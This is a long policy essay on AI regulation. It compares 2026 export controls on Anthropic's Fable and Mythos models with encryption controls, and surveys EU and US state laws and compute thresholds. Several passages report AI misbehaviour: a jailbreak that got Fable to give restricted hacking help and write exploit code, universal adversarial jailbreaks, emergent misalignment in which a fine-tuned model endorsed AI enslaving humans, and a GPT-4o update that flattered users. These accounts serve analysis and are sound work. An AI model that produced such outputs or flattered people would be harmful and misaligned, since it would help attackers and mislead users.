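In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that put some model weights under export control for the first time. The rule required a licence to send weights to most countries, but only for models trained with more computing than almost any developer had then used. It mainly controlled where the weights were physically located, so an American company that wanted to run its best model in a foreign data centre would have had to show that the weights would be safe there.

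The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, so each strong open release would have freed some closed models from control. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains the first exemption by saying that nobody can contain a file after its developer has published it. The government said at the time that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now. Under either reasoning, the government would not have investigated Zimmermann for three years over the publication of his encryption software.

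The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. The Commerce Department said the rule had "stifled American innovation", a complaint aimed largely at its limits on chip exports, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was public and had safeguards that blocked many requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 was better at this than any other model and all but the best human experts.

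Within two days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computers, had found prompts, known as jailbreaks, that got Fable to give restricted information about cyberattacks. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives a timeline for the next day. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, officials called the company and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not describe. The company did not comply. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

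The letter barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign staff. It did not cover Americans or permanent residents, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality on the spot, so it shut everyone out. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic apologised to its customers and called the order a misunderstanding.

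When MIT gave PGP away online in the 1990s, it faced the same requirement and only asked people to confirm that they were American or Canadian. Copies quickly reached Europe. Anthropic followed its order much more literally, which it could do because each use of Fable passed through its servers. Checking identity documents would have let it keep its American customers. But it would also have let any American criminals keep their access, and it would have shut out the British hospitals that, according to a British member of Parliament whom Nolan quotes, were using Fable.

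Officials said that the company had left them no choice. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", a remark repeated by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official said that the company had not taken the request seriously. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials had given no details and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

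The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the workaround was. Fox Business reported that it gave access to Mythos's full hacking ability. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some software and repair its flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cited unnamed sources and reported another motive for the limits, a suspicion that a group linked to China had used the model. Anthropic said nobody in government had raised this with it.

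The limited evidence on the danger favours Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including one of its cheapest. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could have contradicted it. Officials published no evidence of a more serious breach.

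### Why Commerce lifted it

Commerce withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of American organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available again the next day.

Officially, the US lifted the controls because Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to work on standards for later models, and to tell officials about malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique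 more than 99% of the time. The classifier also led to more refusals of harmless requests from programmers. Some news outlets thought that industry criticism and fear of foreign competition had changed officials' minds, but The Next Web notes that no official has said so.

### Did anyone export anything?

In the PGP case, investigators had to decide whether putting a program on a computer that foreigners could access was an export. The legal question in 2026 was stranger because Fable's weights stayed on the servers. A customer in Paris typed a request and received only an answer.

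In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the law covers model weights most clearly, since they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would affect only the foreign employees who work with them, perhaps including people Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Commerce could also argue that some answers are controlled information, such as instructions for building an attack, but that would hardly justify banning every answer to every foreigner. Officials have traditionally not treated foreigners' use of software on American servers as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

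The Harvard Law Review essay reaches a similar conclusion. Commerce has said that the mere possibility of access does not "release" a technology. Its rules on exports inside the United States also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of this. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the object-code rule already allows exports that can be copied with similar effort. In the letter, Commerce also relied on a provision about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, yet it barred people from all of them.

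Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Congress had protected "informational materials" from such controls. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so a court may never rule on the argument, much as Bernstein's judges never reheard his case. The speech argument is probably weaker for model weights than it was for Snuffle, because Bernstein's judges relied on programmers being able to read source code, and nobody can read the hundreds of billions of numbers in a model's weights. The text that users receive is a better candidate for protection, for the same reason that applied to readers of unlicensed books.

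### Encryption, spyware, and now Mythos

TechCrunch titled a June 2026 article "Encryption, spyware, and now Mythos", and Cody's essay makes the historical case in detail. In 2013 the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to control intrusion software, meaning programs that break into computers. Their definitions also covered the tools of people who test networks for their owners. Security researchers protested, and the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule. Cody thinks the order on Fable failed for the same reasons. GPT-5.5 remained on sale, although it had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts in a British government test. Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview had succeeded more often. Cody accepts that export controls on chip-making equipment have slowed China, but says this is because chips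 are heavy and few companies make them, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone can send in seconds.

That last point is true of a file someone already has. But Fable's weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled, and the company stopped all use of the model less than five hours after the letter arrived. No order could have stopped all use of PGP, because each copy worked without Zimmermann. Hosting also let Anthropic spot the Chinese spying campaign of 2025 and close the hackers' accounts.

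The order was therefore enforceable, unlike the encryption controls, but that does not mean it was useful. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that it did not improve safety at all. If Kimi K2.7 could do everything in Amazon's report, anyone who wanted to repeat it on 13 June could download that model and do so. But officials could not be sure on the first afternoon that Amazon had found the worst jailbreak. Hoefer describes a choice between two tests. Under an incremental-risk test, the government controls a model only if it gives an adversary something new. Under a capability test, it controls any model with a dangerous ability, whether or not other models have it. He takes the capability test seriously because nobody can take back an ability that has already spread.

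For most of its history, encryption policy followed a capability test. Officials limited 128-bit programs even when foreigners could buy them elsewhere, and the National Research Council essentially complained that officials ignored this availability. An incremental test, which considers what a product adds to what is already available, is harder for officials to apply, but the government already has an agency that examines the strongest models before release. Cutting off access for a few days while that agency repeats a company's test would be reasonable. Nineteen days without published reasons is harder to defend, and it gave foreign customers grounds to look for suppliers that Washington cannot cut off. A former French prime minister told his country that others can unplug infrastructure they control, which is nearly the same point the National Research Council had made to American software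 companies thirty years before.

### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July 2026. *The Wrong Lever*, a newsletter essay by adakonig, contrasts it with Fable on the grounds that open weights "do not answer the phone". The Commerce Department cannot license an export from China, and Moonshot cannot withdraw the copies that people already have. American companies that publish weights are in a similar position, because the export rules generally do not apply to software that its maker has made public.

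| | RSA encryption | Fable 5, hosted | Kimi K3, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort to create | A few people | A large company and thousands of chips | A large company and thousands of chips |
| Effort to copy | Minutes | Theft of the file, or partial copying by distillation | Hours to download |
| Who can stop its use after release | Nobody | Anthropic | Nobody, though hosting companies can refuse customers |
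| Whom it mainly helps | People with something to protect | Attackers and defenders | Attackers and defenders |

In 1995 Adam Back, a British programmer, wrote the RSA encryption algorithm in a few lines of code. People printed the code on T-shirts as a protest, and wearing one abroad was arguably arms trafficking. AI models are much larger but still easy to copy. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, had a trillion weights, which at about one byte each would take a little over two hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. Running such a model is harder, since it needs a server full of specialised chips. Most people will use Kimi K3 through a company that hosts it, and a government can regulate the hosts in its own country. But a hostile state or a well-funded gang can rent or buy its own chips, so regulating hosts, like earlier controls, works better on casual users than on determined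 ones.

AI differs most from encryption in who can create it. Any good mathematician could have followed Diffie and Hellman's work, and researchers at Britain's signals intelligence agency had found the same ideas a few years earlier and kept them secret. Only a few companies can train a model as strong as Kimi K3, and they depend on chips that governments can count. A government that wants to limit open models has to act through the chips or persuade the developer before publication. Washington can reach Chinese developers only through the chips.

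Kimi K3 also changes which hosted models are worth controlling. Restricting a hosted model weaker than Kimi K3 would not hinder an attacker, who could use Kimi K3 instead. The abandoned rule of January 2025 exempted closed models that open ones had overtaken for this reason. Reflection made the same kind of comparison when it used Kimi K3 to judge how much its own Beam model would help someone plan a biological attack. Restricting a stronger hosted model delays attackers until an open model catches up, which so far has tended to take months. Whether the delay justifies the restriction depends on what people do with that time.

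### Time for repairs

Encrypting a letter protects it, and the harm is indirect. The police or a spy agency may be unable to read something that would have exposed a crime, but they can still search a house or bug a room. Delaying encryption only left honest people with weak protection for longer. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps whoever gets to a flaw first. According to Cody, the defenders in Anthropic's programme had found more than 10,000 serious flaws before the June order, and later attackers could not use the ones they repaired. Delaying public access to such a model therefore gives defenders time to repair flaws, a benefit that delaying encryption never had, provided that the defenders keep their own access. The June order also took Mythos away from them for two weeks.

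Cody also claims that nothing in the technology itself separates attack from defence. For a single request he is nearly right, since a security engineer and a thief can both ask a model to list the weak points in a program. A provider can still judge which of the two is more likely to be asking from the account's history, the software in question, or whether the user goes on to ask for a working attack. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small classifier error does not let through a dangerous one.

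Blocking of this kind is a little like export-grade encryption, because most customers get a weaker product than a trusted few. But a 40-bit key exposed its user to attack, while a refusal leaves the user with less help and a more ordinary model to use instead. Anthropic can also loosen or tighten the classifier for all its customers in a day, whereas export-grade options stayed in other people's software for fifteen years after the rule that led to them ended.

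Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is Hoefer's incremental test, and a score on it in June might have quickly settled the dispute over Fable. The NSA's 1979 agreement with academics similarly tried to define in advance what counted as dangerous, but it failed once companies outside it became the main suppliers. This time the outside suppliers could be open-weight developers, and none of the partners Anthropic names is Chinese.

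## Regulating the use or the tool: how the comparisons entered AI law, 2023 to 2026

American encryption controls applied to the product, so exporters needed a licence for long keys regardless of the buyer. British knife law applies mostly to conduct, such as carrying a blade in the street without a good reason. Legislators drafting rules for general-purpose AI faced the same choice between regulating what people do with AI, such as screening job applicants or faking photographs, and putting duties on the companies that build the underlying models. Most of the everyday comparisons come from people who want to regulate uses.

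### Pens, toasters and electric motors

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted a comic dialogue on Twitter about the invention of the ballpoint pen. In it, critics want to ban the pen because people could use it to write misinformation and hate speech, and a pencil magnate agrees that pens are dangerous and wants the government to license pen makers. LeCun was criticizing established companies that ask for rules to keep out competitors, as the Stationers' Company did. But the comparison overlooks AI's ability to compose text itself, which pens and printing presses lack.

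In "Why AI Will Save the World", published on 6 June 2023, Marc Andreessen answered fears that AI will turn on humanity by writing that it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". On misuse he made much the same argument as LeCun, pointing out that most of the bad things people could do with AI are already crimes. A toaster is an odd model for light regulation, though, because manufacturers must meet electrical safety rules before selling one in Europe.

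Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, made the most careful comparison in his newsletter *The Batch* in June 2024, while arguing against a California bill that would have put duties on developers of large models. He wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, he argued, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. He added that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor.

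The most relevant similarity between a motor and a general-purpose model is that other companies build both into products the original maker never sees. The European Union still regulates motors themselves. Since 2011 it has set minimum efficiency standards for many of them, because an inefficient motor wastes electricity in any machine it drives. Blades and bombs have their own rules. This division is sensible, because a rule should apply to the component if the problem occurs in every product that contains it, and to the finished product if the problem depends on what someone has built. Applying this principle to AI means finding out which problems occur wherever the model is used.

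### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for leaving models alone. By "normal" they meant that AI, like electricity and the internet, is an important technology but still a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so needs no drastic legislation or technical breakthrough. They expected its large economic effects to take decades, because companies must turn new methods into products and then reorganise their work around them.

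Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety goes back to their March 2024 essay "AI safety is not a model property", which Ng cited. A persuasive email written by a model could be honest marketing or the start of a fraud, depending on who receives it and where its link leads, and the model has access to neither fact. They compared trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They would put defences where attacks arrive, such as in email filters and web browsers.

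In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities could justify stopping companies from selling some products. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* gives three marks of an extraordinary measure: it acts on harm that officials only anticipate, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. The order that took Anthropic's Fable offline a month later had all three. Narayanan and Kapoor regard voluntary testing before release as much milder, and they describe the export controls on chips as modest.

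Narayanan and Kapoor draw some of their evidence from software security. For years anyone has been able to download fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software odd inputs much faster than any person could. Defenders adopted them, and had the advantage of knowing their own systems. The precedent is a good one for hacking, though Narayanan and Kapoor admit that there was a period in the early internet when fifteen-year-olds could knock major websites offline. For biological weapons, they rely on controls that apply after someone has obtained advice from an AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

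Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience. Its weakness is political, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation from many agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies. They concede that the US government has a poor record at this kind of work, and that restricting a few AI companies is tempting because the president can do it alone. Officials who doubt that government can deliver resilience therefore have a reason to want some control over models in the meantime.

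By November 2026 their emphasis had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that expects AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and calls for "dramatic institutional change". They still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They also expect very capable models to stay widely available, so they treat training a model to behave well as only one of many defences.

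The same essay criticises people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and want AI to fit around them, for example by banning AI legal advice. Such a ban is a rule on use that applies however good the model is, and it can burden the public more than requiring a developer to publish its test results would. Regulating uses is therefore not always the lighter option, although people who compare AI with pens and motors usually assume it is.

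### Faults that spread to every product

In 2021 Rishi Bommasani, the third member of that group, had led a large Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model" for a model on which other people build many products. The report warned that if everyone builds on the same few models, every product inherits their defects, which is a good argument for looking at models.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. ChatGPT then had about 500 million users a week, some of whom were asking about their health or their marriages. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days later. A rule about a particular use would not have caught the fault, because the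 flattery affected every use. Withdrawing the update fixed it everywhere, which is an argument for putting the duty on whoever controls the model.

Some faults are shared by models from different developers. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used open models to find jailbreaks made of odd characters (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). The same jailbreaks often worked on hosted models that the researchers could not inspect. They succeeded up to 84% of the time against OpenAI's models, but only about 2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude 2. The difference suggests that what a developer does to its model matters, whereas in Ng's comparison the motor maker has little to do.

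Training a model for one task can change its behavior in unrelated ones, which does not happen with separate tools such as a blender and a dialysis machine, even if they use the same kind of motor. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security holes, none of which mentioned ethics or politics. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a class on security. The model had apparently learned something about what sort of assistant to be and applied it beyond coding.

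Generality also causes trouble for laws that depend on a product's intended use. American regulators decide whether software counts as a medical device largely by the use its maker intends. In January 2026 OpenAI said that more than 230 million people were asking ChatGPT health questions every week, although the company does not offer the chatbot for diagnosis or treatment. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, but people were sending 18 billion messages a week, so that share came to about 340 million. A law on apps sold as companions or medical aids could miss far more of this kind of use than it covered.

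Defenders of use rules can rightly reply that a company with figures like these can hardly call common uses unforeseeable. A legislature could hold a developer responsible for uses it knows about, regardless of its terms of service. Rare and dangerous uses are harder to foresee because no usage survey will show them before the first serious case. A developer can find them beforehand only by testing the model for abilities it did not intend to create.

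### The EU adds a category

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, followed the use approach closely. It banned a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, and put strict duties on high-risk uses, including hiring, credit and border control. It required disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes and left most other uses alone. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues trace these tiers to a comparison of AI with electricity or steam power, whose risks depend on where people use them.

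ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the draft was still under negotiation. The draft's tiers classified AI by use, and ChatGPT had no particular use. The European Parliament wanted to impose duties on the makers of foundation models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper, arguing that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such", and said they preferred codes of conduct. French and German start-ups were building their own models at the time, so this position also suited France and Germany. The negotiators reached an agreement in December, and the final Act regulates both uses and models.

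The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however its developer brings it to market, and can be built into many other systems. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a rough test, under which a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video.

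Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft.

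A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other evidence, such as benchmark results or the number of business customers. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new Act. Fines for model providers run up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duties on models began to apply in August 2025. In 2026 the EU postponed most of the rules on high-risk uses until December 2027, so the rules that the three governments resisted took effect well before the ones they preferred. Duties on a handful of model developers were quicker to put into practice than standards for every employer, bank and hospital that uses AI.

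### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California tried to regulate models directly with Senate Bill 1047, which Ng attacked. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could have sued over harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

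Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting or for important decisions, which is the argument from use. He also thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might turn out just as dangerous. The first objection supports regulating how hospitals and banks use AI, while the second supports finding a better way to identify dangerous models.

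Newsom's expert group reported in 2025, and that September he signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the special liability. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a report with each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report dangers. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

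*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting such laws into practice, explains the reasoning. Legislators risk writing bad rules into law if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. The reports should then show which firmer rules, if any, are worth having. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency and auditing, so they are closer to the backers of SB 53 than the argument about tools and uses suggests. They disagree much more with SB 1047.

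New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after obtaining changes that brought it close to SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect in January 2027. According to Singer and colleagues, Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

### Washington and the state laws

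These laws carry few penalties, but the federal government has been trying to remove state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a federal framework that would override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. One safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

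GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft would specifically override state laws on AI development. Its reach therefore depends on the distinction between the tool and its use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act concern development and would most clearly be overridden, while a state law against publishing fake intimate images concerns use and would be more likely to survive. There is a reasonable case for this division, since a developer trains one model for the whole country and fifty sets of training rules would be burdensome. But that case supports replacing the state rules with a federal one, and if neither existed for three years, nobody would be collecting the evidence.

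Anthropic wrote a federal AI safety bill, which leaked in October. David Sacks objected that its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026), though he thought some of its ideas were reasonable for true frontier companies. Safety advocates were angry because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

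The states' laws were still in dispute at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt to pre-empt them since Trump's order. Its central argument, which is orthodox constitutional law, is that Congress can override state law and an agency can do so with authority from Congress, but a president cannot do so by decree.

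### Where to draw the line

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has a large advantage as a sign of a dangerous tool because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Running 10,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, would reach 10²⁵ operations in 12 days and 10²⁶ in 116. Only a well-funded company can do that, so a compute threshold also spares students and small firms the paperwork.

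The compute threshold is a stand-in for danger, as the three-inch limit is in British law on pocketknives. A three-inch blade cuts no better this year than last, but developers keep finding better training methods, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. If these improvements cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *k* each year, an ability that once took *C* operations takes *C*/*k*ᵗ after *t* years. If *k* is 3, an ability that first needed 10²⁶ operations needs about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, and it drops below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ about five weeks later.

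Sacks worried about the opposite error. As chips get cheaper, ordinary companies will eventually train models with 10²⁵ operations, so a fixed threshold will cover more developers who pose little danger and miss more models that do. The 40-bit limit on exported encryption also became outdated, but the products it allowed became less secure over time, whereas the models that fall below the AI threshold become more capable.

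This has already happened to some extent. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that set new records for ability, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took considerably fewer. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN adds that someone at Anthropic confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This matters legally because SB 53 counts later training as well as the first run.

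Kaplan's figure is only an upper limit, so the table uses two hypothetical models below it, one just under 10²⁶ operations and one just under 10²⁵.

| Rule | Status | Line (operations) | Model at 9 × 10²⁵ | Model at 8 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | In force | 10²³, by guideline | Covered | Covered |
| EU, systemic risk | In force | 10²⁵ | Covered | Only if the Commission designates it |
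| Anthropic's leaked federal bill | Draft under revision | 10²⁵ | Covered | Not covered |
| California, SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Not covered | Not covered |
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed | 10²⁶ and $100 million | Not covered | Not covered |

Most of this year's Claude models therefore fall outside the American state laws, and whether the EU's stricter duties apply to them depends on numbers that Anthropic has not published. Anthropic itself is probably still subject to SB 53, because training a single model above the 10²⁶ threshold makes a company a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, a participant in the LessWrong discussion, thinks that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well exceed it. California would then require Anthropic to have a plan for managing catastrophic risks. But the duties to publish a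 report at release and to disclose critical incidents apply only to models above the threshold. If a Claude model below it broke into a hospital's network, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to tell the state. Anthropic publishes test results for smaller models and reported several incidents this year anyway, so the gap matters more for companies that would not disclose such things voluntarily.

Newsom's warning about a false sense of security looks more justified now than it did in 2024, although he was thinking of small, specialised models, and the models that fell below the compute threshold are general ones from one of the largest developers. Outsiders could not have known that they fell below it. Nesov had estimated that one family of Claude models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and revised the figure only after Anthropic's disclosure. Regulators have the same difficulty unless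 they can demand the records.

A company could also try to stay below a threshold by training a very large model for internal use and then cheaply distilling it into a smaller one. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled models if they cost more than $5 million to make. The Commission's guidelines address the problem by counting the operations a developer uses to generate training data.

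Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in May that a breakthrough in cheap training could undo any policy of keeping strong models scarce. Kaplan's figure supports them, and backslashN thinks it is very bad news for proposed treaties that would verify restraint by monitoring large computing centres. The figure is less of a problem for laws like SB 53, which do not try to keep models scarce. A duty to publish test results works as well for a cheap model as for an expensive one, provided the law covers the model.

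Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would cover more Claude models, and a revenue test like California's would answer much of Sacks's objection about start-ups. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper goes further, proposing to regulate large developers as companies instead of regulating models or uses. American law already treats banks and insurers this way, because their products change too fast for rules on each one. Under such a law, Anthropic would have the same duties for a small model as for a large one, and for models it never released. The law would be weakest against small or foreign developers with strong models, such as a firm that has copied much of its model's ability from a larger rival.

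AI companies have meanwhile been looking for a better measure for setting limits. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories agree on common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied that loss does not reflect anything a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149. A limit on loss alone might also lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could make models less safe.

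Anthropic would instead test what a finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI it performs, and would place outside evaluators inside the laboratories. These tests measure danger much more directly than a count of operations does, but they are slow and expensive, and they come too late to decide which developers should prepare for them. A compute threshold can still identify those developers if the law treats it as a reason to examine a model and not as proof that smaller models are safe. The EU's rule comes nearest to this, since the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations. But the Commission first has to learn that the model deserves attention, and developers below the threshold have no duty to notify it.

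## What comparisons do to people's opinions: experiments since 2011

LeCun's ballpoint pen, Andreessen's toaster and Ng's electric motor have all appeared in arguments about AI law, but it is hard to tell whether they changed anyone's mind. People who like the toaster comparison may have opposed regulation before they heard it. A comparison could also shift public opinion without affecting the law. Psychologists have been testing whether metaphors persuade people since at least the 1980s. One of the best-known studies, from 2011, used a story about crime, and other researchers have since tried to repeat it.

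### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two people who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and reform (better schools, more jobs).

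Enforcement made up 74% of the answers after the beast report and 56% after the virus report. Allowing only for sampling error, the true gap could be anywhere from about 9 to 26 points. Earlier, 28 other people had been asked what they would do about a real beast or a real virus. They said they would hunt the beast down and cage or kill it, and trace the virus to its source and stop it spreading. The students seem to have applied the remedy for a real beast or virus to crime, as people do with guns and AI when they say that AI should have the same rules as guns. Only 15 students named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them, and most of the others pointed to the statistics.

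Four further experiments with American adults online tested how this works. Changing one word in the report's opening sentence ("Crime is a beast" or "Crime is a virus") had about as much effect as the fuller wording. Asking people for a synonym of "beast" or "virus" before they read a report that contained neither word had no effect, so the word had to describe crime. The metaphor also had no effect when it came in the last sentence of the report, which suggests that people use a comparison to interpret what comes after it. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a follow-up by the same two psychologists, found that the metaphors influenced even people who could not remember them.

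Thibodeau and Boroditsky pointed out that their metaphors had moved answers by about 18 points or more, while Republicans and other Americans differed by only 8. But nobody had an opinion about Addison before the experiment, which made people easier to influence. The metaphors apparently had no effect on Republicans, whose answers matched the metaphor they had read 49% of the time, about what chance would produce. As a rough baseline, about 64% of people who read the report with neither word suggested enforcement, compared with 71% for the one-word beast version and 54% for the virus version, so "beast" may have pushed people toward enforcement and "virus" away from it. But the people who read the neutral report took part in a separate experiment, and none of the five experiments randomly assigned people to either a metaphor or a neutral report.

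### Attempts to repeat the result

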